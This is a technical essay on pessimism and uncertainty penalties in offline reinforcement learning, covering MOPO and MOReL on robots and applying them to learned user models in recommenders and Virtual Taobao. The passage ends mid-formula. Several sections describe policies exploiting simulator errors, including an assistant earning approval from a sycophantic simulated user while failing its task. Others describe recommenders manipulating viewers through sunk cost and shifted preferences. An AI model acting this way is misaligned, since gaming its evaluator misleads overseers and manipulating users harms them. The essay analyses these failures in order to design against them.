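# Pessimism and uncertainty penalties in learned user models

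## User models, their errors and the idea of a penalty

A user model is learned from recorded interactions and predicts how a person will respond to a system's action, such as whether they will click on a video, buy a pair of shoes or answer an assistant's question. A policy, the rule by which a system picks its next action, may need many attempts before it performs well, and training it on real people is expensive and tries their patience. Companies and researchers therefore train recommenders, shop search engines and assistants against user models. But the user model also scores the policy, so the policy can do well by choosing actions whose effects the model predicts wrongly.

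Robotics researchers have the same problem with learned models of motion, and they address it by subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward wherever a prediction looks unreliable. Using this penalty with models of people raises three separate questions, and a good answer to one is no evidence about the others. The first is whether the penalty stops policies that exploit the model's errors. The second is whether it stops manipulation, which works on real people and needs no error in the model. The third is how much helpful behavior it blocks only because nobody has tried it yet.

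### Training against simulated users

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trying actions and collecting reward. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes recommendation in these terms, with information about the user as the state, the recommended item or items as the action, and the user's clicks as the reward. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the state more concretely, as a vector that summarizes the items a user has already seen and her feedback on them. The reward r might be 1 for a click and 0 for none, or the time she spends on a video. The user model takes a state s and an item a and returns an estimated reward r̂, and another function computes the next state, s′ = f(s, a, r̂).

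Suppose the logs contain a user who has watched four cooking videos, and the policy recommends a fifth. The user model predicts six minutes of viewing, and f adds those six minutes to her history as if she had watched them. The policy then picks again from the new state. Repeating this for some number of steps produces a rollout. The training algorithm adds up the predicted rewards along the rollout, r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It then adjusts the policy to make choices that lead to high totals more likely.

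From the second step on, the model works from a history that includes its own predictions, so errors can compound. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), the source of the penalty that Gao and colleagues use, starts rollouts from logged states and runs them for a set number of steps.

A user simulator is a user model that serves as the environment for training or testing. A language model prompted to behave like a customer is one example. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes older simulators, which rely on handcrafted or learned models of choice, and recent language-model simulators, which add user profiles, memory and reasoning. The newer simulators can talk, which is useful, but fluency doesn't guarantee accuracy. *SR-Agent* (2026) cites an evaluation in which language-model simulators still differed systematically from human behavior.

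Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed set of logged interactions, with no new trials. One reason to use it, according to Chen and colleagues, is that a very poor decision on a live site can lose a lot of money. The behavior policy is the earlier policy, or mix of policies, that produced the logs. It limits what the user model can learn, because the logs contain no responses to items that policy never showed.

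### Why overestimates win

A model that errs upward as often as downward becomes harmful once an algorithm picks the option with the highest prediction. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example with a thousand actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the others gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01. The logs contain 10,000 tries of the first action and one try of each of the rest. By luck, about ten of the 999 bad actions will have given a reward on their one try, so each of those ten averages 1 in the logs, while the good action averages about 0.99. An algorithm that chooses the highest average therefore picks a bad action almost every time, despite practically unlimited data on the good one.

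They also prove a general bound. Let f(x) be the true value of an option x and f̂(x) its predicted value. Let x* be the best option and x̂ the one with the highest prediction. Then, for a finite set of options, the loss from choosing x̂ satisfies

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ minₓ [f(x*) − f̂(x)] + maxₓ [f̂(x) − f(x)].

The minimum stays small as long as the prediction for one good option is reasonably accurate, while the maximum stays small only if no option is greatly overestimated. Underestimating a mediocre item does no harm because nobody would have picked it anyway, but a single large overestimate can lose nearly all the available value. Such an overestimate is more likely when there are more options.

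Buckman and colleagues grant that the thousand-action example may look contrived, but they expect real problems to resemble it, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data contain little information about most policies. The point about limited data seems to hold for recommenders. Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, point out that a deployed recommender skews the data its successors learn from, because it does not show items at random. Gao and colleagues conclude that a trained model can therefore overestimate how much people like items that seldom appear in the logs.

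Model exploitation means scoring well in the user model because of responses that real people would not give. A response pattern found in the simulator but not in people is a simulator artifact. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of sycophancy, where a simulated user agrees with an assistant's errors. The assistant can then raise its reward by getting the simulator's approval while failing at the task, a danger that *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls "user-simulator hacking".

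### Support, uncertainty and the penalty

The support of the logs is the set of situations and actions that they cover well enough to learn from. Outside this set the model extrapolates, sometimes well. A designer would like a warning when the extrapolation is poor.

The relevant quantity is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data rather than from randomness in the user's behavior. If a user clicks on half the football videos recommended to her, an estimate of that rate is nearly worthless after one recommendation but reliable after ten thousand. Even with a reliable estimate, a model still can't predict whether she will click on the next video.

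A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models on the same data, for instance on different random resamples of it, and compare their predictions. The spread between the predictions, called ensemble disagreement, is small where the logs are dense and larger where they are empty, because there the data don't constrain the predictions. It is only a proxy for error, since models that share a false assumption can make the same wrong prediction. Buckman and colleagues objected in 2020 that ensembles lack a good theoretical justification as a source of penalties.

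With such an estimate u in hand, the designer replaces the predicted reward by a penalized one:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a).

The uncertainty penalty is λu, where λ is the penalty weight. Training then runs as before, with r̃ in place of r̂. Setting λ = 0 leaves every prediction unadjusted. As λ grows, an action needs either a high prediction or good supporting data to score well. Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the penalized total is a lower bound on the total reward a policy would actually receive, though in practice they have to estimate the model's error with heuristics.

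This is one form of pessimism, which means valuing an action at the low end of the values consistent with the data. Among the thousand actions above, the low end is near zero for an action that was tried once and happened to succeed, and just below 0.99 for the good action. A pessimistic rule therefore almost always chooses the good action.

For the penalty to work, u has to differ between actions in the right way. Buckman and colleagues note that subtracting the same large constant from every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. Yu and colleagues want u to follow the model's estimated error, so that the penalty can differ among unfamiliar actions. If u measures only distance from the logs, a good new action and a bad one at the same distance get the same penalty. Pessimism reduces overestimates by accepting more underestimates, which fall on whatever has little data behind it. According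 to Gao and colleagues, this lets popular items crowd out the rest.

### Responses that are false and responses that are harmful

A recommender rewarded for engagement may learn to steer people into a very long video series. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and explains it by the sunk cost fallacy. Viewers keep watching because of the hours they have already put in, long after they have stopped enjoying the series. A user model that predicts a lot of viewing here is correct. The fault is in the reward, which counts the viewing but not its effect on the viewer.

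For judging uncertainty penalties, manipulation means influence that raises the measured reward by exploiting a user's real weakness or shifting her preferences, against her interest. Carroll and colleagues sort definitions of manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and report no consensus on which of these a definition needs. The definition used here requires incentive and harm, but not intent or covertness, so it includes tricks that the user can see through but that still work on her. It excludes beneficial nudges such as making organ donation the default, which some people would call manipulative.

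Some manipulation happens slowly through preference shifts, which are changes in what a person wants that result from what the system shows her. Such shifts can help a system maximize engagement because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Ordinary metrics do not penalize these changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that even a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would count as performing well as long as she stayed engaged. Planning over many steps also makes such shifts more feasible, since no single recommendation can make someone an addict but a long sequence of them might.

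A policy that exploits errors in the user model fails at deployment because real people do not click as predicted, whereas a manipulative policy does get the predicted clicks. A more accurate simulator therefore helps against exploitation but does not protect against manipulation. It could even make manipulation easier to learn, since the simulated people would share real people's weaknesses. *MIMESIS* (2026), a work on learned user simulators as training environments, acknowledges that its measures of task performance and simulator fidelity do not cover users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare, so a higher reward gives no assurance that the user benefits, particularly where the task is persuasion.

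The penalty has the same limitation as the more accurate simulator. It depends on u, which measures ignorance about the user's response. If earlier recommenders showed a manipulative item to millions of people, u is very small for that item, so the item receives very little penalty.

### Four videos and one penalty weight

In an invented numerical example, a recommender is rewarded for engagement, measured in minutes watched, and has to choose one of four videos for a user.

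The first is a useful cooking lesson of a familiar kind. The second is an episode of a series that people keep watching because of sunk cost, and the logs contain plenty of data on it. The third is a three-hour recording, longer than anything in the logs. The user model has learned that people spend more minutes on longer videos, so it extrapolates to a long watch time, but most people close this one after a minute. The fourth is a new course that would help the user a lot and that she would watch, but the logs contain nothing like it.

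Let u be the standard deviation across three models. The models predict 6.5, 7 and 7.5 minutes for the series, so r̂ is 7 and u is 0.5. They predict 3, 9 and 15 minutes for the three-hour recording, so r̂ is 9 and u is 6. The right-hand columns show the penalized reward r̂ − λu at four penalty weights.

| Video | r̂ | u | True engagement | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
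| Familiar useful lesson | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.5 |
| Manipulative series | 7 | 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 6.85 | 6.75 | 6.5 |
| Three-hour recording (artifact) | 9 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 7.2 | 6 | 3 |
| New helpful course | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6.2 | 5 | 2 |
| New helpful course, if u were 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7 |

If we exclude the last row for now, the recording ranks first when there is no penalty, and the user watches it for one minute. The recording stays ahead until 9 − 6λ = 7 − 0.5λ, at λ = 2/5.5, or about 0.36. Above that value the series ranks first, however large λ becomes. Neither helpful video ever ranks first. The lesson has the same u as the series but a lower prediction, so the penalty lowers both by the same amount and the lesson stays two minutes behind. The new course always ranks below the recording for the same reason.

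Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increases real engagement from one minute to seven, which looks like an improvement if engagement is the only measure. The penalty stops the policy from exploiting the model's errors, as intended, but the policy now recommends the series, which is manipulative. Without the series in the catalog, the policy chooses the familiar lesson for every λ above about 0.73. The penalty moves the policy toward items that are well covered in the logs, so its effect depends heavily on what earlier recommenders showed users.

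Now suppose the models agree about the new course, so its u is 1 instead of 6. This could happen if the course is new as an item but shares the features that matter with videos that the logs cover well. The course passes the recording when 8 − λ exceeds 9 − 6λ, which happens for λ above 0.2, and it stays ahead of the series while 8 − λ exceeds 7 − 0.5λ, which holds for λ below 2. For λ between 0.2 and 2, the penalty therefore rejects the artifact and lets the helpful novelty through. The penalty helps only to the extent that the uncertainty estimate distinguishes artifacts from real novelties, and no choice of λ can make up for an estimate that fails to distinguish them.

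That window is hard to find because the designer sees r̂ and u but not the column of true engagement. Buckman and colleagues point out that tuning a similar parameter for the strength of pessimism requires trying each resulting policy in the real environment, which offline learning rules out.

Even inside the window, the series lost on minutes, seven against eight, and its harm did not affect the result. If the user would have watched the new course for only six and a half minutes, and the user model had predicted that with the same u of 1, the series would have outscored the course at every λ.

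## Robots and simulated bodies: where the penalty was developed

The penalized reward r̂ − λu comes from MOPO (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization), a method that Yu and colleagues tested on simulated robots in 2020. Most earlier offline methods kept the new policy close to the behavior policy. Yu and colleagues wanted to let the new policy move further from it, because logs often come from mediocre policies and the new task may differ from the one the robot was doing when the logs were recorded. This required weighing the gain from leaving the data against the risk. They derived the penalty from a proof whose assumptions matter to anyone applying the penalty to models of people.

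### How model error becomes a penalty

Let T(s, a) be the real distribution of the next state after action a in state s, and let T̂(s, a) be the learned one. For a walking robot, the state includes joint angles and velocities, and the action drives the joints. The proof assumes that the reward function r is known, so only the predicted motion can be wrong. Let J(π) be the expected discounted total reward of a policy π in reality, and Ĵ(π) its expected discounted total reward in the model. The proof bounds the difference between J(π) and Ĵ(π).

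Imagine that the policy runs in the model for the first j steps and in reality from then on, and call the expected total Wⱼ. Then W₀ equals J(π), and Wⱼ approaches Ĵ(π) as j grows, so the gap between the two is the sum of all the differences Wⱼ₊₁ − Wⱼ. Neighboring totals differ in a single transition, which happens in the model in one case and in reality in the other. Before discounting, that transition changes the total by

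G(s, a) = E[V(s′) | s′ ~ T̂(s, a)] − E[V(s′) | s′ ~ T(s, a)],

where V(s′) is the real total that π would collect from s′ onward. Adding up the discounted differences gives what Yu and colleagues call the telescoping lemma:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ Ê[G(s₀, a₀) + γG(s₁, a₁) + γ²G(s₂, a₂) + …].

Here Ê is an average over rollouts in the model, which a designer can generate without touching the robot.

In an invented example, a legged robot is about to leap. The model predicts that it will land upright with probability 0.9, but the real probability is 0.5. If landing upright is worth 60 points from then on and falling is worth 0, the model overestimates the value of the leap by G = 54 − 30 = 24 points before discounting.

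Nobody can compute G directly, because V depends on the real dynamics. But V can't be arbitrarily large. If every reward lies between −r_max and r_max, then V lies between −c and c, where c = r_max/(1 − γ). Let d(s, a) be the largest difference between T̂ and T in the average of any function whose values stay between −1 and 1. It is 0 when the prediction is perfect and never exceeds 2. Then

|G(s, a)| ≤ c · d(s, a).

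For the leap, with r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, c is 100 and d is 0.8, so the bound is 80, while the actual error is 24. The bound is loose because it uses only the range of V, so it must also cover falls that lose far more reward than this one. Yu and colleagues also give an alternative that assumes V changes smoothly with the state and measures how far the predicted next state is from the real one. They prefer the cruder version because a designer usually cannot check the smoothness assumption.

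The distance d still depends on the unknown T. At this point the proof assumes a function u with d(s, a) ≤ u(s, a) for every state and action, which Yu and colleagues call an admissible error estimator. Setting λ = γc then gives the lower bound

J(π) ≥ J̃(π) = Ê[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − λu(sₜ, aₜ))].

So a policy's penalized total reward in the model never exceeds its real total reward. In this derivation, the discount factor and the range of rewards determine λ.

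The guarantee for the learned policy takes one more definition. Let ε_u(π) be the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model, so that Ĵ(π) and J(π) differ by at most λε_u(π). Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalized total. For any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) = Ĵ(π) − λε_u(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λε_u(π).

The first inequality is the lower bound, and the second holds because π̂ maximizes J̃. The equality follows from the definition of the penalized total. The last step allows for the possibility that the model underestimated π. Uncertainty about π therefore counts twice, once through the penalty and once through the model's possible error.

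### What the guarantee covers

The learned policy does nearly as well in reality as any policy whose consequences the model can predict reliably. That should include the behavior policy, because the model learned from its data, so the learned policy shouldn't do much worse than the behavior policy. It also has to come close to any better policy that stays where u is small.

The guarantee holds even when the data on bad policies is poor. Buckman and colleagues prove a similar result with a parameter α that runs from 0 (no pessimism) to 1 (full pessimism). Their bound on the loss includes the uncertainty of the least understood policy, multiplied by 1 − α, and the uncertainty of a good comparison policy, multiplied by 1 + α. Full pessimism removes the first term and doubles the second, as in MOPO, which is worthwhile when the logs cover at least one good policy well.

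The penalty is a bad trade when the logs barely cover the best policy, because ε_u is then large and the theorem permits a large loss relative to that policy. The permitted loss also grows quickly with the length of the task. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99 and total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100. If u averages just 0.01 along a policy's path, ε_u is 1 and the permitted loss is 198, almost the entire range. For long tasks, the theorem is better read as an argument for the form of the penalty than as a guarantee about a particular policy.

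### The working algorithm

To put the proof into practice, Yu and colleagues train seven neural networks on the logs and keep the five that best predict a held-out set of 1,000 transitions. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state and the reward. At each step of a rollout, the policy picks an action, and a randomly chosen network from the five generates the next state and reward. The program then subtracts from that reward λ times the largest standard deviation that any of the five predicts. On the standard benchmark, rollouts last only one or five steps, so errors have little time to compound. The policy then learns from batches that are 5 percent logged data and 95 percent model output.

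Yu and colleagues use predicted standard deviation in place of the admissible estimator, and acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee. Since u may now be too small or too large, λ must be tuned to compensate. For most benchmark settings, they tried rollout lengths of 1 and 5 with penalty weights of 1 and 5 and reported the combination with the best final performance, a kind of tuning that isn't possible in purely offline learning.

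A network's predicted spread also differs from disagreement between networks. A network that learns from noisy outcomes should predict a wide spread however much data it has. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore label MOPO's measure "max aleatory" (aleatory means due to randomness). They also point out that the simulated bodies in the usual benchmark are deterministic. With no real noise in the outcomes, every prediction error comes from too little data or an unsuitable model, so the predicted spread can serve as a proxy for uncertainty from those two sources.

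### A hard cutoff instead of a penalty

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) developed a stricter version at the same time. They call a combination of state and action known if the model's prediction is guaranteed to lie within a set distance of the truth, and unknown otherwise. Any unknown combination sends the simulated robot into an extra state called HALT, where it stays forever and collects a large negative reward. In practice, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the program treats a combination as unknown when the predictions of an ensemble of models differ by more than a threshold.

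The cutoff does not penalize an action just below the threshold, but it removes all the reward that would have followed an action just above it. Yu and colleagues argue that their gradual penalty allows a policy to take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. In the earlier example of four videos, any threshold between 0.5 and 6 minutes of disagreement would rule out both the three-hour recording and the new helpful course, while the manipulative series would keep its full seven minutes.

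A cutoff can also exclude cases the model predicts correctly. Kidambi and colleagues note that "unknown" means nobody can guarantee the prediction is accurate, though it may be. More data near the action in question helps, as does a better representation of the state, such as one based on physics.

Their guarantee makes the cost of missing data explicit. Let τ be the number of steps before the best possible policy first takes an unknown action. The bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one contains the term

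(2r_max/(1 − γ)) · E[γ^τ].

This term is zero if the best policy never leaves known territory. If the best policy starts with an unknown action, the term equals the full range of possible totals, and the guarantee rules nothing out. More data shrinks the terms for the model's error within known territory, but this one remains. Kidambi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the worst-case loss of any offline algorithm, which matches their own bound up to logarithmic factors. So no offline method, pessimistic or not, can guarantee finding the most helpful behavior if it lies outside the logs. A method can still do better than the worst case when the model happens to extrapolate well.

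On standard benchmarks, MOReL had the best results in 12 of 20 task-dataset combinations, compared with 5 for the best earlier algorithm. Both designs are still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in unknown regions, as MOReL does, but then assigns a reward of zero instead of a large negative one. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes penalties on individual predictions as the typical method, but argues that they overlook how uncertainty about the dynamics affects long-term reward. NEUBAY, another offline method, drops explicit pessimism.

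### Results on simulated bodies

Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO (Model-Based Policy Optimization), the older method they built it on, which trains on model rollouts without a penalty. The standard test was D4RL, a collection of logged data from tasks that include three simulated bodies: a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Each body had four kinds of logs: data from a random policy, data from a partly trained policy, everything a policy did while it was learning, and combined data from a good policy and a weaker one. Scores run roughly from 0 for random behavior to 100 for an expert.

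MOPO had a higher average score than MBPO in 11 of the 12 settings. Averaged over all twelve, MOPO scored about 37 and MBPO about 24. The gap was widest for the half-cheetah with combined good and weaker data, at 63 against 10, though MOPO's score there had a standard deviation of 38 over six training runs. MBPO did better only for the hopper with the same kind of data, where it scored 56 and MOPO 24. A policy that only imitated the logs scored 112 in that setting.

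MOPO did less well on logs from a single partly trained policy, where methods that stay close to the logged behavior beat it on all three bodies. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in such logs vary too little for the model to generalize. This weakness matters for recommenders because a site that has run one recommender for a year probably has logs more like these than like the varied logs of a policy that is still learning.

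Two further tasks required the policy to go beyond the behaviour in the logs. In the first, the logs came from a half-cheetah learning to run, and Yu and colleagues changed the reward to include height as well. In the second, they used logs of a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run straight ahead, and rewarded it for running at a 30-degree angle. They also ran MOPO without the penalty on these two tasks and two of the ordinary ones. The table gives average total reward and standard deviation across training runs.

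| Task | MOPO | MOPO without penalty | MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, run (varied logs) | 6,406 ± 35 | 6,409 ± 429 | 5,598 ± 1,285 |
| Walker, walk (varied logs) | 1,916 ± 611 | 1,421 ± 359 | 1,022 ± 586 |
| Half-cheetah, run and jump | 4,017 ± 144 | −981 ± 5,625 | 2,971 ± 1,262 |
| Ant, run at 30 degrees | 2,531 ± 137 | 19 ± 49 | 14 ± 66 |

In ordinary running with varied logs, the penalty did not change the average result but made results more consistent across runs. In the two new tasks, the jumping policies ranged from very good to disastrous without the penalty, and the ant made almost no useful progress. With the penalty, both policies beat the best single run in their logs, which scored 1,809 for jumping and 2,312 for the angled run.

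This is the best evidence from robotics on the third question, about helpful behavior that nobody has tried, and it is encouraging. The policy learned useful behavior that was not in the logs, and the penalty seems to have made this possible by keeping the policy away from the model's worst errors. However, the logs were unusually helpful because they covered the whole course of learning, and the researchers could write down exactly what counted as a good jump.

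The policy's score also fell as the target angle increased. At 45 degrees the ant scored 2,571, below the best logged run of 3,169. At 60 degrees it scored 841, no better than the average run in the logs, and at 90 degrees it scored −503. Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO cannot generalize to tasks whose states lie completely outside the data.

One test of MOPO used a simulated HIV patient instead of a robot, with the policy setting the doses of two drugs. MOPO scored 13,485, while the best logged course of treatment scored 15,986 and a policy that could learn by trial and error in the simulator scored 25,716. The offline policy missed a much better treatment that more experimentation would have found.

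### The penalty on physical robots

Falls that could damage a physical robot do no harm in simulation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) applied uncertainty-penalized offline training with a learned model to two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. They claim this is, to their knowledge, the first use of the method for full-scale tasks on a physical robot.

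Li and colleagues' learned model of motion, named RWM-O in one version of the paper and RWM-U in the revision, predicts the next observation from the last 32, then takes its own predictions as input. It has five output networks on a shared base, and each predicts a mean and a variance. They use the variance between the five means as u, which leaves out the noise in the world that the predicted variances estimate. They then train the policy with MOPO-PPO, which combines MOPO's penalized reward with PPO, a training algorithm common in robotics. Their rollouts last 100 steps, or two seconds of motion, so errors have far more time to build up than in MOPO's short rollouts.

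That makes the quality of u critical. Li and colleagues checked it by having the model predict ANYmal D's motion from recorded data and comparing the predictions with the robot's actual motion. The prediction error grew over the rollout, and the uncertainty estimate rose with it.

Li and colleagues also varied the penalty weight, λ. With a small λ, the policy relied on wrong predictions and did badly under the real dynamics. With a large λ, the robot often stood still or made small, useless movements, presumably because standing still is easy to predict. A weight of 1.0 gave steady progress. They warn that the right value may differ from task to task.

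The simulation experiments compared penalized and unpenalized training on three tasks: reaching with a robot arm, walking with the G1 robot, and walking with the ANYmal D robot. They used four kinds of logs, ranging from random to expert behavior. MOPO-PPO, which uses the penalty, outperformed the unpenalized methods throughout. The difference was clearest in walking, where policies trained without a penalty collided and fell. In reaching, omitting the penalty hurt performance less when the logs covered the task well.

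For a hardware test, they trained a walking policy for ANYmal D on logs from the robot itself. They collected about an hour of data (180,000 transitions) by giving the robot random velocity commands. Before each command, the program predicted where the robot would end up and drew a new command if that point lay outside a safety boundary. The resulting policy ran on the robot.

Li and colleagues explain that so little data gave reasonable results because all of it came from an expert policy that never fell. The model had to be accurate only within a narrow range of good walking, and the penalty kept the new policy inside that range. Training was still not fully stable. The recordings lacked information on when the feet and knees touched the ground, which the program needed to compute the reward accurately. Adding simulated data that included these contacts solved much of the problem. In the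 revised work, policies that learned from a mixture of real and other data outperformed those trained by trial and error in simulation alone.

The penalty works on real machines, at least for walking, by keeping the policy from exploiting the model's errors. However, walking within the range of an expert's recordings is much less novel than the half-cheetah's jump.

### Four conditions for using the penalty on people

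Gao and colleagues have applied MOPO's penalty to video recommendation, so it matters in practice whether the argument for the penalty carries over from robots to people. That depends on four conditions, all of which robots meet better than people do.

The proof assumes that the dynamics, T, are the same when the logs are recorded and when the policy is deployed. Gravity and the length of a robot's leg do not change in that time. Joints wear out and floors get slippery, but an engineer can notice this and record new data. A person may get bored with cooking videos, have a child, or learn to ignore a certain kind of headline. She may also change because of what the system shows her. In principle, a designer could satisfy the assumption by including her tastes, boredom and knowledge in the state, but the logs contain mostly clicks and viewing times. The penalty does not detect such changes.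 If the networks learned from millions of old clicks, they will make nearly the same outdated prediction, so u will be small.

**The reward measures what the designer wants.** The reward for ANYmal D adds points for following the commanded speed and subtracts them for faults such as knee contacts, high torque and a tilted body. An engineer can watch the robot and see if the formula has produced a bad gait. Yu and colleagues still list reward design among the remaining risks, because it is hard to specify a reward that matches human objectives. The difficulty is much greater for a recommender, because the viewer's interests are harder to measure than minutes watched. When minutes watched and the viewer's interests diverge, the lower bound still holds for minutes watched, but not for the viewer's interests. Manipulation violates the condition that the reward measures what the designer wants,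 and a perfect uncertainty estimate would not fix that.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that both MOPO and MOReL assume a known reward function. A program can compute a robot's reward from any predicted state, but a click is the user's own response, so the user model has to predict it. Yu and colleagues show how to extend the theory to this case by treating the reward as part of the next state. The estimator then has to bound the error in the reward as well as in the rest of the state.

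No practical uncertainty estimator is guaranteed to bound the model's error, even for robots. But researchers can test an estimator in a simulator, which gives them the true outcome for any state and action. Yu and colleagues replaced their penalty with the model's true error and got 3,819 points on the jumping task, slightly less than the 4,017 with their own estimate. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares several penalties with the true error in rollouts of a simulated hopper, and ensemble variance follows it most closely. It also reports that uncertainty tracks the model's error better than it tracks distance from the logged data. If that also held for models of people, a penalty could leave a good new recommendation alone while still lowering the score of one that looks good only because the model is wrong.

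The evidence from simulated bodies is mixed, though. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found on control and driving tasks that ensembles do not necessarily capture the error that matters. They got better results with an estimate based on distance to the nearest logged examples, measured in a way that accounts for the learned dynamics. Benechehab and colleagues got better results from a single well-calibrated model than from an ensemble.

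Even the test is difficult with people, because nobody can put the same viewer back into the same state and show her something else. People's behavior is also noisy, which can make MOPO's use of predicted standard deviation misleading. Suppose half the viewers of a comedy watch ten minutes and half watch none, and nothing in the logs separates the two groups. The average is 5 minutes and the standard deviation is also 5, however much data there is. A news clip that everyone watches for about 4 minutes has a standard deviation of 0.5. With MOPO's penalty, the clip ranks first for any λ above 0.22, although the model is right about both videos. The penalty prevents no exploitation in this case and only favors videos that get a predictable response. The ensemble disagreement used by Li and colleagues would avoid this particular mistake.

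Adequate coverage is easier to get in robot logs than in user logs, partly because a roboticist can improve it on purpose. An hour of random commands inside a safety boundary was easy to collect. Showing people random videos, or having an assistant give random answers, drives them away and may harm them, so the skew in their logs is harder to correct. The laws of motion also help a model extrapolate from its data, which may be why a simulated ant that had run straight ahead could run at 30 degrees. How a user responds to a cooking lesson reveals much less about how she would respond to a course unlike anything she has seen. She might value the course greatly, but MOReL would treat recommending it as an unknown action. If the best policy starts with that recommendation, MOReL's guarantee is vacuous from the first step.

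## Virtual Taobao: search policies trained on simulated shoppers

Two years before MOPO, a team from Nanjing University and Alibaba encountered model exploitation in a model of shoppers and added a guard against it. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes their project to use reinforcement learning to improve product search on Taobao, one of the largest online retail platforms. When a shopper sends a request, the search engine ranks the matching products and shows her a page of them. She then buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. The engine gets a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise.

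The team built a simulator from about 400 million records and trained the search policy inside it. They collected the records by running a random search policy on live Taobao traffic reserved for experiments. These logs should cover a wider range of rankings than logs from one carefully tuned engine.

### How the simulated shoppers work

The simulator first needs customers. Shi and colleagues started with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two competing neural networks. The generator turns random noise z into an artificial customer G(z), including her request, and the discriminator D tries to tell artificial customers from real ones. An ordinary GAN mostly produced the commonest kinds of customer. Their variant, GAN-SD (GAN for Simulating Distributions), trains the generator to maximize the average of

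D(G(z)) + αH(V(G(z))) − βKL(V(G(z)) ‖ V(x)),

where x is a real customer and V is the customer's type. The entropy H is larger when the generated customers are spread more evenly over the types. The KL divergence measures how far the generated mix of types is from the real one. Shi and colleagues set both weights, α and β, to 1. They generated a million customers and found that the proportions by search category, purchasing power and a third feature were close to Taobao's.

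The simulated customers must then respond to what the engine shows them. To model these responses, Virtual Taobao introduces MAIL (Multi-agent Adversarial Imitation Learning), which uses the logs to learn one policy for the customers and one for the platform. The two policies interact to produce simulated sessions, which a discriminator compares with logged ones. Both policies earn reward for sessions that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. Training the policies in turns would have required a very large search, so MAIL trains them together as a single joint policy.

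Shi and colleagues learned the customer model and the search engine's policy together, although it would have been simpler to use Taobao's existing search policy and learn only the customer model. The simulator's purpose was to change the search policy, and a customer model trained with only one fixed engine might respond unrealistically to another. Learning both together exposes the customer model to a changing engine, which should help it generalize.

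The evidence for this choice is mixed. Shi and colleagues trained a search policy in a simulator built from one day's data and tested it in simulators built from data a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over a random policy lasted longer with MAIL than with behavior cloning, which fits the recorded responses directly. With behavior cloning, the policy was worse than random after a month. But all these tests took place in simulators, so they could not reveal a flaw that the simulators shared.

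Shang, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation*, made a closer comparison at the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing, which recommends programs to drivers to help them complete more orders. When they learned the recommendation policy and the drivers' responses together, the simulated trend in completed orders had a correlation of 0.81 with the real trend, compared with 0.50 when they kept the recorded recommendations fixed. However, the fixed version predicted individual responses better.

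Shang and colleagues also object that MAIL assumes only two agents. Suppose a concert brings drivers many extra orders on a night when the platform happens to promote a certain program. A model trained without data on the concert will attribute the extra orders to the program. Ensemble disagreement could easily miss this error, since all the models would tend to share it. Virtual Taobao is partly protected because a random search policy does not adjust its rankings to outside events, but few companies have logs from a random policy.

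### The Action Norm Constraint

Shi and colleagues observed that Virtual Taobao behaved more like the real site when the policy being tested was similar to the one that had produced the logs. A powerful training algorithm such as TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) easily found policies that did well in the simulator but badly on the real site.

An obvious remedy is to penalize a new policy for its distance from the old one. But a company often cannot write down its old policy, because the logs record what the engine did and not the rule it followed. In this project the old policy was the random one that the team had deployed, but they wanted a method that would also work with an unknown and complex engine. They noticed that most of the logged actions had something in common that was easy to measure. An action in Virtual Taobao is a vector of numbers that determines the ranking, and the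 norm, or length, of most logged vectors was small. The Action Norm Constraint (ANC) therefore reduces the reward for long vectors:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) / (1 + ρ · max{‖a‖ − μ, 0}).

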